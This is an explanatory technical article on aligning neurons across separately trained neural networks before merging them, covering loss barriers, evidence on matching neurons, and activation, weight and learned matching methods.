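# Aligning neurons across neural networks before merging them or transferring knowledge between them

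## What aligning neurons means and why merging may need it

Neuron alignment means finding which hidden unit in one neural network corresponds to which hidden unit in another, then reordering one of the networks so that corresponding units are in the same positions. People mostly do it before model merging, which combines the weights of two or more trained networks into one network of the same size. It may also help transfer a learned skill from one network to another. Merging may need alignment because two networks can behave almost identically but store the same knowledge in different positions, so averaging their weights position by position mixes unrelated weights.

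### Layers, neurons and their order

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant (a bias) to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each one separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and changes negative ones to zero. Each number a hidden layer outputs for a given input is the activation of one neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, one channel counts as one neuron.

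Leaving out biases, a network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W2 ReLU(W1 x)

Row i of W1 holds the incoming weights of neuron i, and column i of W2 holds its outgoing weights. The numbering of the neurons is arbitrary. To renumber them, take a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, and set

W1′ = P W1 and W2′ = W2 Pᵀ

Reordering the hidden neurons with a permutation matrix P, which replaces W1 with P W1 and W2 with W2 Pᵀ, does not change the network's output. ReLU acts on each number separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result, ReLU(P W1 x) = P ReLU(W1 x). The new output is therefore W2 Pᵀ P ReLU(W1 x), which equals W2 ReLU(W1 x) because Pᵀ P is the identity matrix. This property is called permutation symmetry. If the layer has biases, they are reordered along with the rows of W1. In a deeper network, every hidden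 layer has its own permutation, so a matrix that connects two hidden layers has both its rows and its columns reordered. The inputs and outputs keep their order because each position has a fixed meaning outside the network, such as a particular pixel or class.

### Averaging two copies of the same function

A two-neuron network is enough to show the damage. Suppose model A computes the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Model B has the same two neurons in the other order, so its incoming weights are −1 and 1, and its outgoing weights are also 1. For the input 3, A's activations are (3, 0) and B's are (0, 3), and both models output 3.

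Averaging the weights gives both neurons an incoming weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged model outputs 0 for every input. Swapping B's two neurons first makes B's weights identical to A's, and the average then computes |x| exactly.

Averaging the two models' outputs would also have given |x| without a swap, but that is an ensemble, which requires running both models on every input. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) likewise distinguishes ensembles, which combine predictions at run time, from merging, which combines parameters into one model that takes no more computation to run than either parent. A naive merge is the plain average of the weights, without reordering the neurons first.

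### The loss barrier

To measure how badly a merge goes, researchers look at more than the midpoint. Write θA and θB for the full sets of weights of the two models, and L for the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The straight line between the models consists of the blends

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θA + λ θB, with λ running from 0 to 1

The loss barrier is the largest value along this line of

L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ) L(θA) + λ L(θB)]

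The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the weighted average of the two parents' losses. For the |x| models, the blend at λ computes |1 − 2λ| · |x|. With squared error as the loss and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the barrier is 1/3, reached at the midpoint, where the blend always outputs zero. After the swap, the barrier is 0.

Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero. The term comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which sampled 30 points along the line between two models and accepted a rise in error below 2% to allow for noise. Earlier work had found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks, but these don't help with averaging, because the average of two models lies on the straight line between them.

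Papers do not all define the barrier the same way. Frankle and colleagues subtract the plain mean of the two parents' errors, and Song and Zheng subtract the larger of the two losses. Suppose one parent has a loss of 0.2, the other 0.6, and the loss climbs steadily from one to the other. The definition above and Song and Zheng's both give a barrier of zero, but subtracting the plain mean gives 0.2. The three definitions agree when the parents are equally good. The barrier as defined above also cannot fall below zero, because the difference is already zero at either end of the line, so a merged model that beats both parents may have the same barrier as one that only equals them.

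### The conjecture of one shared region

The two |x| models differ only in the order of their neurons. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that real networks come close to this. They considered networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights step by step on small random batches of examples. For most such networks, they proposed, one can reorder the neurons so that no barrier remains between any two of them. These apparently separate solutions would then lie in a single low-loss region, or basin. The formal version applies only to networks above some unspecified width (number of neurons per layer), and only with high probability over training runs, so a barrier that remains between two narrow networks does not refute it.

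Nobody can test this by trying every order, because a layer of n neurons has n! orderings and the numbers for different layers multiply. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the total at about 10^3498 for a network with three layers of 512 neurons, and at 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

Entezari and colleagues therefore argued indirectly. They took one trained network, shuffled its neurons at random to make a set of artificial "solutions", and compared the barriers within this set with the barriers between networks trained separately. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets behaved alike, both before and after a search for better orderings. In the deeper image networks, the VGG and ResNet families, barriers stayed high in both sets and the search could not lower them. A perfect ordering exists for the shuffled copies by construction,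 but the search missed it, so its failure on separately trained networks does not show that they lack a good ordering. The similarity between the sets is suggestive, but two sets can have similar barriers for different reasons.

They also proved a limited version for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. With a suitable reordering, the blended network's output approaches the blend of the two networks' outputs as the layer widens. The guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to h^(−1/(2d+4)), up to logarithmic factors, where h is the width and d the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving that gap takes about 17 million times as many neurons, so the theorem helps explain why reordering works but gives no useful guarantee in practice. Song and Zheng cite a later proof, by Ferbach and colleagues in 2024, that covers sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with SGD.

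Later experiments have supported part of the conjecture. Ainsworth and colleagues reached a zero barrier between two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, once the networks were wide enough. On the much larger ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67% compared with a naive merge but did not remove it. They also built by hand a pair of good solutions that no reordering of neurons connects. SGD did not produce this pair, so it does not contradict the conjecture, but it does mean that any single region depends on the training procedure and not on the architecture alone.

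*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the existing evidence supports only the claim that each pair of networks can be connected by some reordering of neurons. The stronger claim, that one fixed reordering connects a network to all the others at once, had only early support at that point, from barriers among three networks that fell as the networks grew wider. Merging two models requires only the pairwise claim.

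### Shared and separate starting points

Whether a particular merge needs alignment depends first on where the models came from. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two known ways to obtain linearly connected networks: training both from a common parent, or permuting the neurons of one of two independently trained networks. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), makes a similar distinction. The main obstacle is neuron order for models trained on one task from different random starts, and interference between tasks for models fine-tuned on different tasks from one base.

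Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network, usually on narrower data. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) begin with every neuron in the same position and doing the same job. Song and Zheng argue that later training mostly preserves this correspondence, so averaging can work directly. They also give a bound that explains why closeness helps:

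L(average) − ½ [L(θA) + L(θB)] ≤ (c/8) ‖θA − θB‖²

Here c limits how sharply the loss surface curves, and the last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay near each other, which keeps the right-hand side small. For separately trained models, reordering B's neurons to bring its weights closer to A's tightens the bound, which is a reason to reorder them. For the |x| models, the swap reduces the squared distance from 8 to 0.

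In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged fine-tuned models without aligning their neurons. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, gathered twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, and merged subsets of those versions. Most merging methods left accuracy across sixteen benchmarks close to that of the base model. Only the simplest method, which adds up the fine-tuned models' changes to the base, reliably improved on it, and the average gain was generally under 1%. The merged models did not collapse, as expected when fine-tuned models share their base model's neuron ordering, but avoiding collapse does not guarantee a better model.

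Merging works much worse for models trained from separate starting points. Song and Zheng note that naively merging two independently trained networks typically ruins performance, even when both are about equally accurate. Ainsworth and colleagues measured a substantial drop in performance when they interpolated between separately trained image classifiers without first matching their neurons.

For merging, a shared start usually has to be a partly trained network, because sharing the same random initial weights is not enough. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of copies from identical random weights, changing only the order of the data and the random alterations applied to the images. For all but the smallest network, the error along the straight line between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. When they trained one network for a while before copying it, the copies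 became linearly connected. The amount of training needed before copying varied with the network and the task. It was about 3% of the full training run for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and about 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

These copies also complicate the idea that barriers come only from neuron order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed even the randomness of the data, slightly perturbed one of two identical copies, and trained both in exactly the same way. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce a large barrier at the end. Matching the two networks' neurons by their weights did not lower it. They acknowledge that a better matching algorithm might have, but think this unlikely because the same method somewhat lowers barriers between networks with different random starts. They think the copies had learned different functions. If that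 is right, no reordering will repair the merge.

Directly averaging fine-tuned models can also fail. Kwok and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on other data before fine-tuning are orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, but stability varied widely between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes reduced it. When they fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, on two tasks that test whether one sentence answers or follows from another, the most heavily pre-trained version had the largest barriers. Direct averaging is a sensible first attempt when models share a checkpoint, but measuring the barrier takes so little compute that there is little reason to skip it.

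### What has to be true for matching to help

Matching neurons to merge separately trained networks relies on three assumptions, and the merge can fail if any of them is false. First, the networks must have learned the same features, meaning that most neurons in network A have a counterpart in network B that responds to roughly the same thing. Second, it must be possible to find these counterparts. Third, the average of two matched neurons must still do the job that each did separately.

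All three claims were trivially true in the |x| example, but a small change breaks the one about shared features. For inputs between −1 and 1, the formula 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2 ReLU(x) also equals |x|. This model, C, also has two neurons, but one of them switches on at −1, and no neuron in model A does. There are only two ways to pair C's neurons with A's, and neither gives a useful merged model, even though A and C agree on the whole range. Pairing the two ReLU(x) neurons with each other gives a merged model that computes 0.5 + 1.5 ReLU(x), which is wrong almost everywhere. The other pairing gives 0.5 for every input.

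Even when a good correspondence exists, an algorithm still has to find it. Matching algorithms compare neurons by their activations or weights, or train the correspondence directly, but they check only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that failing to find a connecting permutation therefore does not prove that none exists. A high barrier after matching may mean that the features differ or that the search missed a good match, and the barrier alone does not show which.

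Averaging can fail even after a good search for matching neurons, because real matches are approximate. Two neurons that respond to similar things will still respond differently to some inputs. Averaging them smooths out those differences and weakens the signal passed to the next layer, where the same thing happens again.

A successful merge does not prove that matching was the cause. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) raises the possibility that sufficiently wide networks merge well without reordering. A low barrier after matching is therefore little evidence that matching helped, unless it is compared with the barrier for the same two models merged without matching.

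## Whether separately trained networks contain matching neurons

Researchers can look for matching neurons without merging the networks. They run both networks on the same inputs and compute the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Researchers have found that some neurons have close counterparts in a separately trained network, but many have none. The share with counterparts depends on the layer, the architecture and the size of the model.

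### Correlations layer by layer

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) started this line of work in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks on ImageNet, each from a different random start. All four were based on AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and their accuracies were nearly equal, from 58.65% to 58.84%. The table gives the share of neurons in one network that had no counterpart in another with a correlation above 0.5.

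| Convolutional layer | Neurons in the layer | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Most neurons in the first layer, which mainly detects edges and blobs of colour, have a counterpart in the other network, but almost none in the fourth layer do. Matches also vary in quality within a layer. Correlations in the first layer ranged from about 0.3 for the worst pairs to nearly 1 for the best, which Li and colleagues took to mean that some features are rare and that training does not always produce them. Matching by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, made little difference, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

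Li and colleagues paired neurons in two ways. The looser method matched each neuron in one network with its most correlated neuron in the other, so several neurons could share a partner. The stricter method allowed only one-to-one pairs, which reordering neurons requires. The two methods agreed for most neurons, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one pair was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may devote different numbers of neurons to the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six filters and the other with five, the sixth filter must be paired with a leftover filter that may have almost nothing to do with faces.

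Li and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting had failed. A third method grouped neurons from both networks into clusters. In one cluster, four neurons from one network and three from the other all responded to green objects.

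### Matches between groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared whole groups of neurons, which should reveal more overlap if neurons correspond in groups, but they found less than they expected. They say a set of neurons X in one network matches a set Y in the other if weighted sums of Y's activations reproduce every neuron in X to within a relative error ε, and vice versa. They use weighted sums because the next layer computes them anyway, so two groups that can reproduce each other supply it with the same information. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with every neuron in both layers and keeps removing any neuron that the remaining ones on the other side cannot reproduce.

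Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each setup, using VGG and ResNet architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the largest match was very small, and in deep networks it was close to empty. Layers near the output sometimes matched well, which they attribute to the task, since two accurate classifiers must produce similar outputs and the layers just before the output must therefore be similar too. Layers near the input are also alike because they receive the same images and have few parameters per filter. Even in these layers, almost none of the matches could be broken down into matches between single neurons or small groups.

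This looks much worse than Li and colleagues' result, but the test is also much stricter. At ε = 0.3, the tolerance that Wang and colleagues used to examine one layer near the input, two single neurons match only if the cosine similarity of their activations is at least 0.95. Accepting a similarity of 0.5 would require a tolerance of about 0.87. The removal procedure makes the test stricter still, because each neuron it removes leaves fewer to reproduce the others. Wang and colleagues themselves asked whether the networks had learned different representations or whether their measure was bad. Their results are evidence against near-exact correspondence, but they provide little evidence about the looser resemblance that a merge might still use.

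### Whether individual neurons matter at all

Two networks could have the same overall geometry but spread it over their neurons in arbitrary ways. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested this on dozens of vision models in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. They mapped each layer of one network onto the same layer of another in three ways: by reordering neurons, by rotating or reflecting the whole set of activations, and by any linear map. Reordering scored lowest and linear maps highest, as expected, since each kind of map is a special case of the next. The gaps are more informative than the ranking. Linear maps did only slightly better than rotations or reflections, while reordering was clearly behind both.

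To test whether the reordering score was meaningful, Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network's activations and matched the neurons again. A rotation preserves the information in a layer but changes how it is distributed across neurons. If the original neurons were arbitrary directions, the score would not change. For VGG19 on ImageNet, scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 across layers before the rotation and from 0.17 to 0.56 after it. Across the four ImageNet architectures, the unrotated score was between 3% and 202% higher than the rotated one, depending on the layer. The advantage was usually smaller on CIFAR-100, and in one ResNet-50 layer the rotation slightly raised the score. So individual neurons recur in convolutional networks, although much of what the networks share does not match neuron by neuron.

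The scores also depend on the inputs. On 17 altered image sets, such as sketches and silhouettes, early layers aligned under rotation about as well as they did on ordinary images, but deeper layers diverged. A correspondence measured on one dataset may therefore be weaker on another. The audit may slightly understate the overlap because it used only the centre pixel of each channel and would miss features slightly off-centre.

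Vision transformers gave a different result. Their reordering scores were statistically the same with and without the random rotation, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that separate runs do not settle on the same axes. However, they measured the class token, a vector that summarises the image and is part of the residual stream in a standard vision transformer. No nonlinear function acts on the coordinates of that stream one at a time, so little in training favours one set of axes over another. The hidden neurons in the feed-forward layers (MLPs) do pass through such a function and need a separate test.

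### Larger models have a smaller share of matching neurons

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for matching neurons in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They ran about 10 million tokens of text, or 50,000 images, through two models and counted two MLP neurons as a match only if each was the other's most correlated partner. They call these Rosetta Neurons. Their number grew in proportion to the model's neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.68, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about five times as many matches.

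The most useful comparison for merging is between two models that differ only in their random seed. Dravid and colleagues made this comparison with Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same mixture of text.

| Pythia model | MLP neurons | Matched between two seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
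| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Before training, the same procedure found between 51 and 143 matches in these models. In a separate check on trained models from different families, Dravid and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the two models' activations came from different text, and found only about 20 to 100 matches. Most of the matches are therefore real, but their number does not directly indicate how well a merge will work. The procedure sets no minimum correlation, and it can pair neurons from different layers, which a merge that only reorders neurons within each layer cannot use. It also misses neurons whose fairly good counterparts match other neurons better.

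*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that recur across random seeds and found a smaller share in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) warns that the scoring method could have produced this difference. The score subtracts a baseline, the neuron's best correlation with randomly rotated neurons, and that baseline may rise with model size. Dravid and colleagues subtract no such baseline, so the objection does not apply to their count.

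They explain the falling share as competition for a limited number of neurons. Rank the features by importance, and let feature r have importance w_r proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let s_r be the strength of feature r in its cleanest neuron, divided by the strength of everything else in that neuron. Their model assumes that training allocates the available neurons N so as to maximise

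Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The solution gives clean neurons to the most important features and leaves the rest mixed together. The number of features with a clean neuron grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N. The exponent of 0.68 measured in Pythia corresponds to a β of about 1.5. The model also predicts the correlation between two networks' neurons for the same feature. If both have the same s, it is s/(1 + s), so a correlation of 0.5 means that the feature accounts for half of each neuron's variance.

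If this is right, matched neurons should respond to fewer unrelated things than unmatched ones, and the difference should grow with model size. Dravid and colleagues found both. In language models, matched neurons' output weights concentrated on a few vocabulary tokens, more so in larger models, while the average concentration for unmatched neurons stayed near zero. In vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared one visual feature. As models grew, the answer was yes more often for matched neurons and less often for unmatched ones. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a similar link in four ImageNet networks, two convolutional networks and two transformers. In all twelve directed pairs, more selective neurons had a higher best correlation with any neuron in the other network.

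The matched neurons also affect predictions more than unmatched ones do. Dravid and colleagues zeroed the 2,672 neurons of Pythia-160M that had a match in GPT-2, about 7% of the total. The model's predictions became much worse than when they zeroed the same number of unmatched neurons in the same layers. The pattern is not universal, though, as DINOv3, a family of vision models whose training constrains its intermediate layers, showed no clear trend with size.

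The falling share of matching neurons is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that loss barriers shrink as networks widen. Both findings can hold, because the larger Pythia models are deeper as well as wider, and because a low barrier may not require most neurons to have an individual counterpart. But it would be a mistake to assume that wide networks merge successfully because nearly all their neurons match.

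### Same features, different neurons

Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by having each neuron respond to several features that rarely occur together. This is called superposition, and it means that two networks can represent the same features without having any matching neurons.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give two cases. In the first, each neuron in network A responds to one feature, and a neuron in network B responds equally to three. Its correlation with each of the three corresponding neurons in A is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and for n features it is 1/√n. In the second, both networks combine features in pairs, but A uses (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on while B uses (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. With equal weights and uncorrelated features, each neuron's best match has a correlation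 of 0.5. Reordering the neurons cannot improve on this, and averaging the neuron for (1, 2) with the one for (2, 3) gives a neuron that responds to all three features.

They showed that training can produce this situation. They trained pairs of small networks, differing only in their random initialization, to reconstruct 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even for the features that both networks had learned, almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network, which represents the activations with a larger set of units, only a few of them active at a time. Matching these units instead of the neurons gave much higher scores for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. The score fell for the 8-neuron pair, possibly because the two networks had few features in common.

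Rotating the activations does not solve the problem either. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) studies two standard similarity scores that do not change when activations are rotated. When two networks pack the same n features into m neurons in unrelated random ways, and m is much smaller than n, both scores are close to m/n. Two networks with identical features can therefore score near zero, and can score lower than two networks that share only some features but pack them less tightly. In the paper's simulations, the features remained recoverable as long as few were active at once.

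However, recovering the features does not make the networks easy to merge, because reordering neurons cannot undo the different ways the two networks mix features. This is one motive for methods that can match a neuron to a combination of others. The recovered features are also an imperfect reference point. *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds share only some of their units.

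### What a trained connecting layer can join

Another way to compare two networks is to stitch them together. Researchers freeze the first part of network A and the last part of network B, then train a small layer to connect them. If the combination is as accurate as B, many have taken this as evidence that the networks encode similar information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that this inference is unsafe. The connecting layer in that study turned each of A's channels into a weighted sum of all the others, with a normalization step before and after.

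One study joined an image classifier to a network that recognises birdsong, and trained the connecting layer to assign ten ImageNet classes to the ten bird classes. The combination reached 88.4% accuracy when the networks were joined just before the final classification layer, but only 15.4% when they were joined before the first block. The birdsong network scored 78.0% on its own task. The study then replaced the image classifier with clustered noise, made by choosing a random vector for each class and adding random variation to it. Accuracy reached 100% when the noise was fed into an ImageNet classifier at its fourth block or later, but stayed below 5% at the two earliest points.

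Their explanation is that the inputs to the connecting layer already form well-separated clusters, one for each class. The layer only has to send each cluster to a region that B assigns to some class, whatever the clusters represent. When they added more noise so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) raises a related concern, that connecting layers trained on the final output can be "overly forgiving".

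A successful stitch is therefore poor evidence that two networks contain matching neurons. But the result does not show that neuron matching finds false correspondences, because reordering neurons adds no trained layer. A reordering cannot mix channels, rescale them, or learn which cluster should go with which class. The same limits apply to learned matching if it is restricted to reorderings, even though it uses the training loss.

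Neuron matching has a milder version of the same problem. A one-to-one algorithm returns a complete pairing even for two networks with nothing in common, so the pairing means little unless the correlations are high. Even a high correlation shows only that two neurons respond together on the inputs used. Smith and colleagues built a set of handwritten digits in which each digit always appears on its own background colour, such as red for zero. On these images, a neuron that detects red would correlate strongly with one that detects the shape of a zero. Most of that correlation would disappear if the background colours were random.

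## Finding the match by activations, by weights or by training

Even when two networks share many features, merging them requires an algorithm to match their neurons. Most methods take one of three approaches. Activation matching compares how neurons respond to the same inputs, weight matching compares their connections, and learned matching trains the correspondence to lower the merged model's loss.

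| | Activation matching | Weight matching | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Unlabelled inputs, sometimes only a few dozen | None | Training data and a loss |
| Gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Time | One pass over the inputs, then one calculation per layer | Seconds to a few minutes | A training run, usually with a new search at every step |
| Main weakness | The match depends on the inputs | The search can stop at a poor match | Cost, and a match that may suit only one pair of models |

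### Matching by activations

The first step is to run both models on the same n inputs and record the activations in each layer. For a layer with d neurons this gives two tables, Z_A and Z_B, each with a row for every neuron and a column for every input. The best reordering P minimises

‖Z_A − P Z_B‖²

Reordering the rows of Z_B does not change its norm, so expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on P. Minimising the difference is therefore the same as maximising the total similarity of the paired neurons, measured by the dot product of their rows. Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked equally well.

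Suppose a layer has three neurons and the similarities are as follows.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Taking the best remaining pair at each step does not give the highest total here. It pairs A1 with B1 (0.9), then A3 with B3 (0.4), and leaves A2 with B2 (0.2), for a total of 1.5. Pairing A1 with B2 instead lowers A1's score by only 0.1 and frees B1 for A2. The total is then 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.4 = 2.05, the highest of the six possible matchings.

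Li and colleagues also tried a looser pairing that lets neurons share a partner. Its total here would be 2.15, but A1 and A2 would both pair with B1, and B2 would be dropped. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) points out that such a pairing can change what network B computes, which reordering its neurons never does.

Finding the best one-to-one match is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in time that grows with roughly the cube of the layer's width. The best known is the Hungarian algorithm. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) used another, the Jonker-Volgenant algorithm, from the Python library SciPy. In a plain network the layers can be matched separately, so a mistake in one layer does not affect the matches in others. In a residual network, layers that add to the same residual stream must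 share one order, so the algorithm has to match them together.

Activation matching needs few inputs and no labels. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, found that 25 inputs were enough for their activation-based method to beat a naive merge, although they typically used 100 to 400. They also suggest choosing inputs to favour particular classes or domains. However, a match based on unrepresentative inputs may be wrong for other inputs.

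A newer variant records only whether a neuron is active, not how strongly it responds. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, gives each ReLU neuron a signature of ones and zeros, one for each input. The distance between two neurons is the fraction of inputs activating at least one of them that activate only one. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes neither the network's function nor the signature, so this rescaling doesn't affect the match. To save time, Kutomanov compresses each signature to 512 numbers with MinHash.

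The only test used two networks with 32 hidden neurons each, trained to tell whether a point in the plane lies inside an ellipse. The average distance between matched neurons was 0.156 with the full signatures and 0.170 with the compressed ones, and both produced the same match for 28 of the 32 pairs. Half of the pairs were less than 0.1 apart, but two were more than 0.75 apart. These distances are hard to interpret because each neuron in such a layer is active on one side of a straight line, and with 32 lines in each network, many would have a close neighbour in the other by chance. Kutomanov did not merge the networks, so it is not yet known whether these matches are better for merging than those from ordinary activation matching.

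### Matching by weights

Weight matching needs no data at all. It looks for the reordering π of all B's hidden layers that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's:

minimise ‖θA − π(θB)‖², which is the same as maximising θA · π(θB)

The dot product splits into one term for each weight matrix. For a network with L weight matrices it is

⟨W1ᴬ, P1 W1ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W2ᴬ, P2 W2ᴮ P1ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_Lᴮ P_{L−1}ᵀ⟩

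where ⟨X, Y⟩ means multiplying the corresponding entries of X and Y and adding up the results. With one hidden layer there is only one permutation to find, and the problem is an ordinary assignment problem. With two or more hidden layers, the matrices in the middle involve two permutations at once, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best total, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

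Their algorithm finds an approximate solution one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's neurons in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer ℓ at random and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Score every pair of neurons in that layer by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights. In matrix form the scores are S = W_ℓᴬ P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ.
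4. Solve the assignment problem for S and reorder the layer.
5. Repeat for all the layers until nothing changes.

No step can lower the total, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the algorithm always stops. But it may stop before it finds the best match. For example, a network could have two hidden layers of two neurons each, with first and last weight matrices that are 0.5 times the identity matrix and a middle matrix that is the identity. Swapping the neurons in both hidden layers of a copy leaves the copy's middle matrix unchanged. The total similarity between the two networks is then 2, all from the middle matrix. Swapping the neurons back in one layer lowers the total to 0.5, while swapping them back in both raises it to 3 and makes the networks identical. The algorithm changes one layer at a time, so it never finds this match. Activation matching would find it at once, because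 it compares the neurons in each layer directly.

In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) shuffled the neurons of VGG11 and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet and tested whether several algorithms could restore the original order. Weight matching put every neuron back in its place. The earlier search by Entezari and colleagues had failed on shuffled copies of networks this deep, so the algorithms have improved. But a shuffled copy is an easy case, because every neuron has an exact duplicate.

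### Training the match

Learned matching aims directly at what the merge needs, a low loss for the averaged model:

minimise L(½ (θA + π(θB)))

Gradient descent cannot optimize a reordering directly, because it works by small changes and reorderings are discrete. Ainsworth and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which keeps an extra set of weights, θ̃, that training can change freely. At each step they use the weight matching algorithm to find the reordering of B closest to θ̃, average the reordered B with A, and measure the loss on some training data. They then update θ̃ with the gradient, computed as if the reordering step were not there. They start with θ̃ equal to θA, so the first reordering is the weight matching solution, and training improves on it.

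Finding the match by training takes far more computation than finding it by activations or weights, because every training step includes a search for a matching. One alternative allows fractional matches during training, such as 70% of one neuron and 30% of another. Sinkhorn's algorithm produces these matches by rescaling the rows and columns of a table of positive numbers in turn until each sums to 1. The result changes smoothly as the numbers in the original table change, so gradient descent can adjust them to improve the match. A final step rounds the result to a one-to-one match.

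Another approach is to train a separate network to predict the match. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2024) introduces DEEP-ALIGN, which takes the weights of two models and outputs a match for each layer in a single pass. Some of its training examples paired a network with a copy whose neurons had been shuffled and whose weights had added noise, so the correct match was known. Others paired different networks with no known match. Training DEEP-ALIGN requires a collection of trained models with the same architecture, which someone with only two models to merge will not have.

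### How the three methods compare

Later work started from the comparison in *Git Re-Basin*. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier, with activation matching slightly behind the others. After weight matching or learned matching, the averaged model had a lower test loss than either parent. On ImageNet, a barrier remained despite the 67% reduction, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspected this was because their networks there were too narrow. Learned matching gave slightly better results than weight and activation matching, which performed similarly. Ainsworth and colleagues considered weight matching a good compromise because it was orders of magnitude faster.

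Later results are less favourable to weight matching. Navon and colleagues measured the loss barriers between separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers after each kind of matching.

| Method | Small convolutional network | VGG11 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive merge | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Weight matching | 0.66 | 1.56 | 2.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.33 |
| Sinkhorn-based training | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
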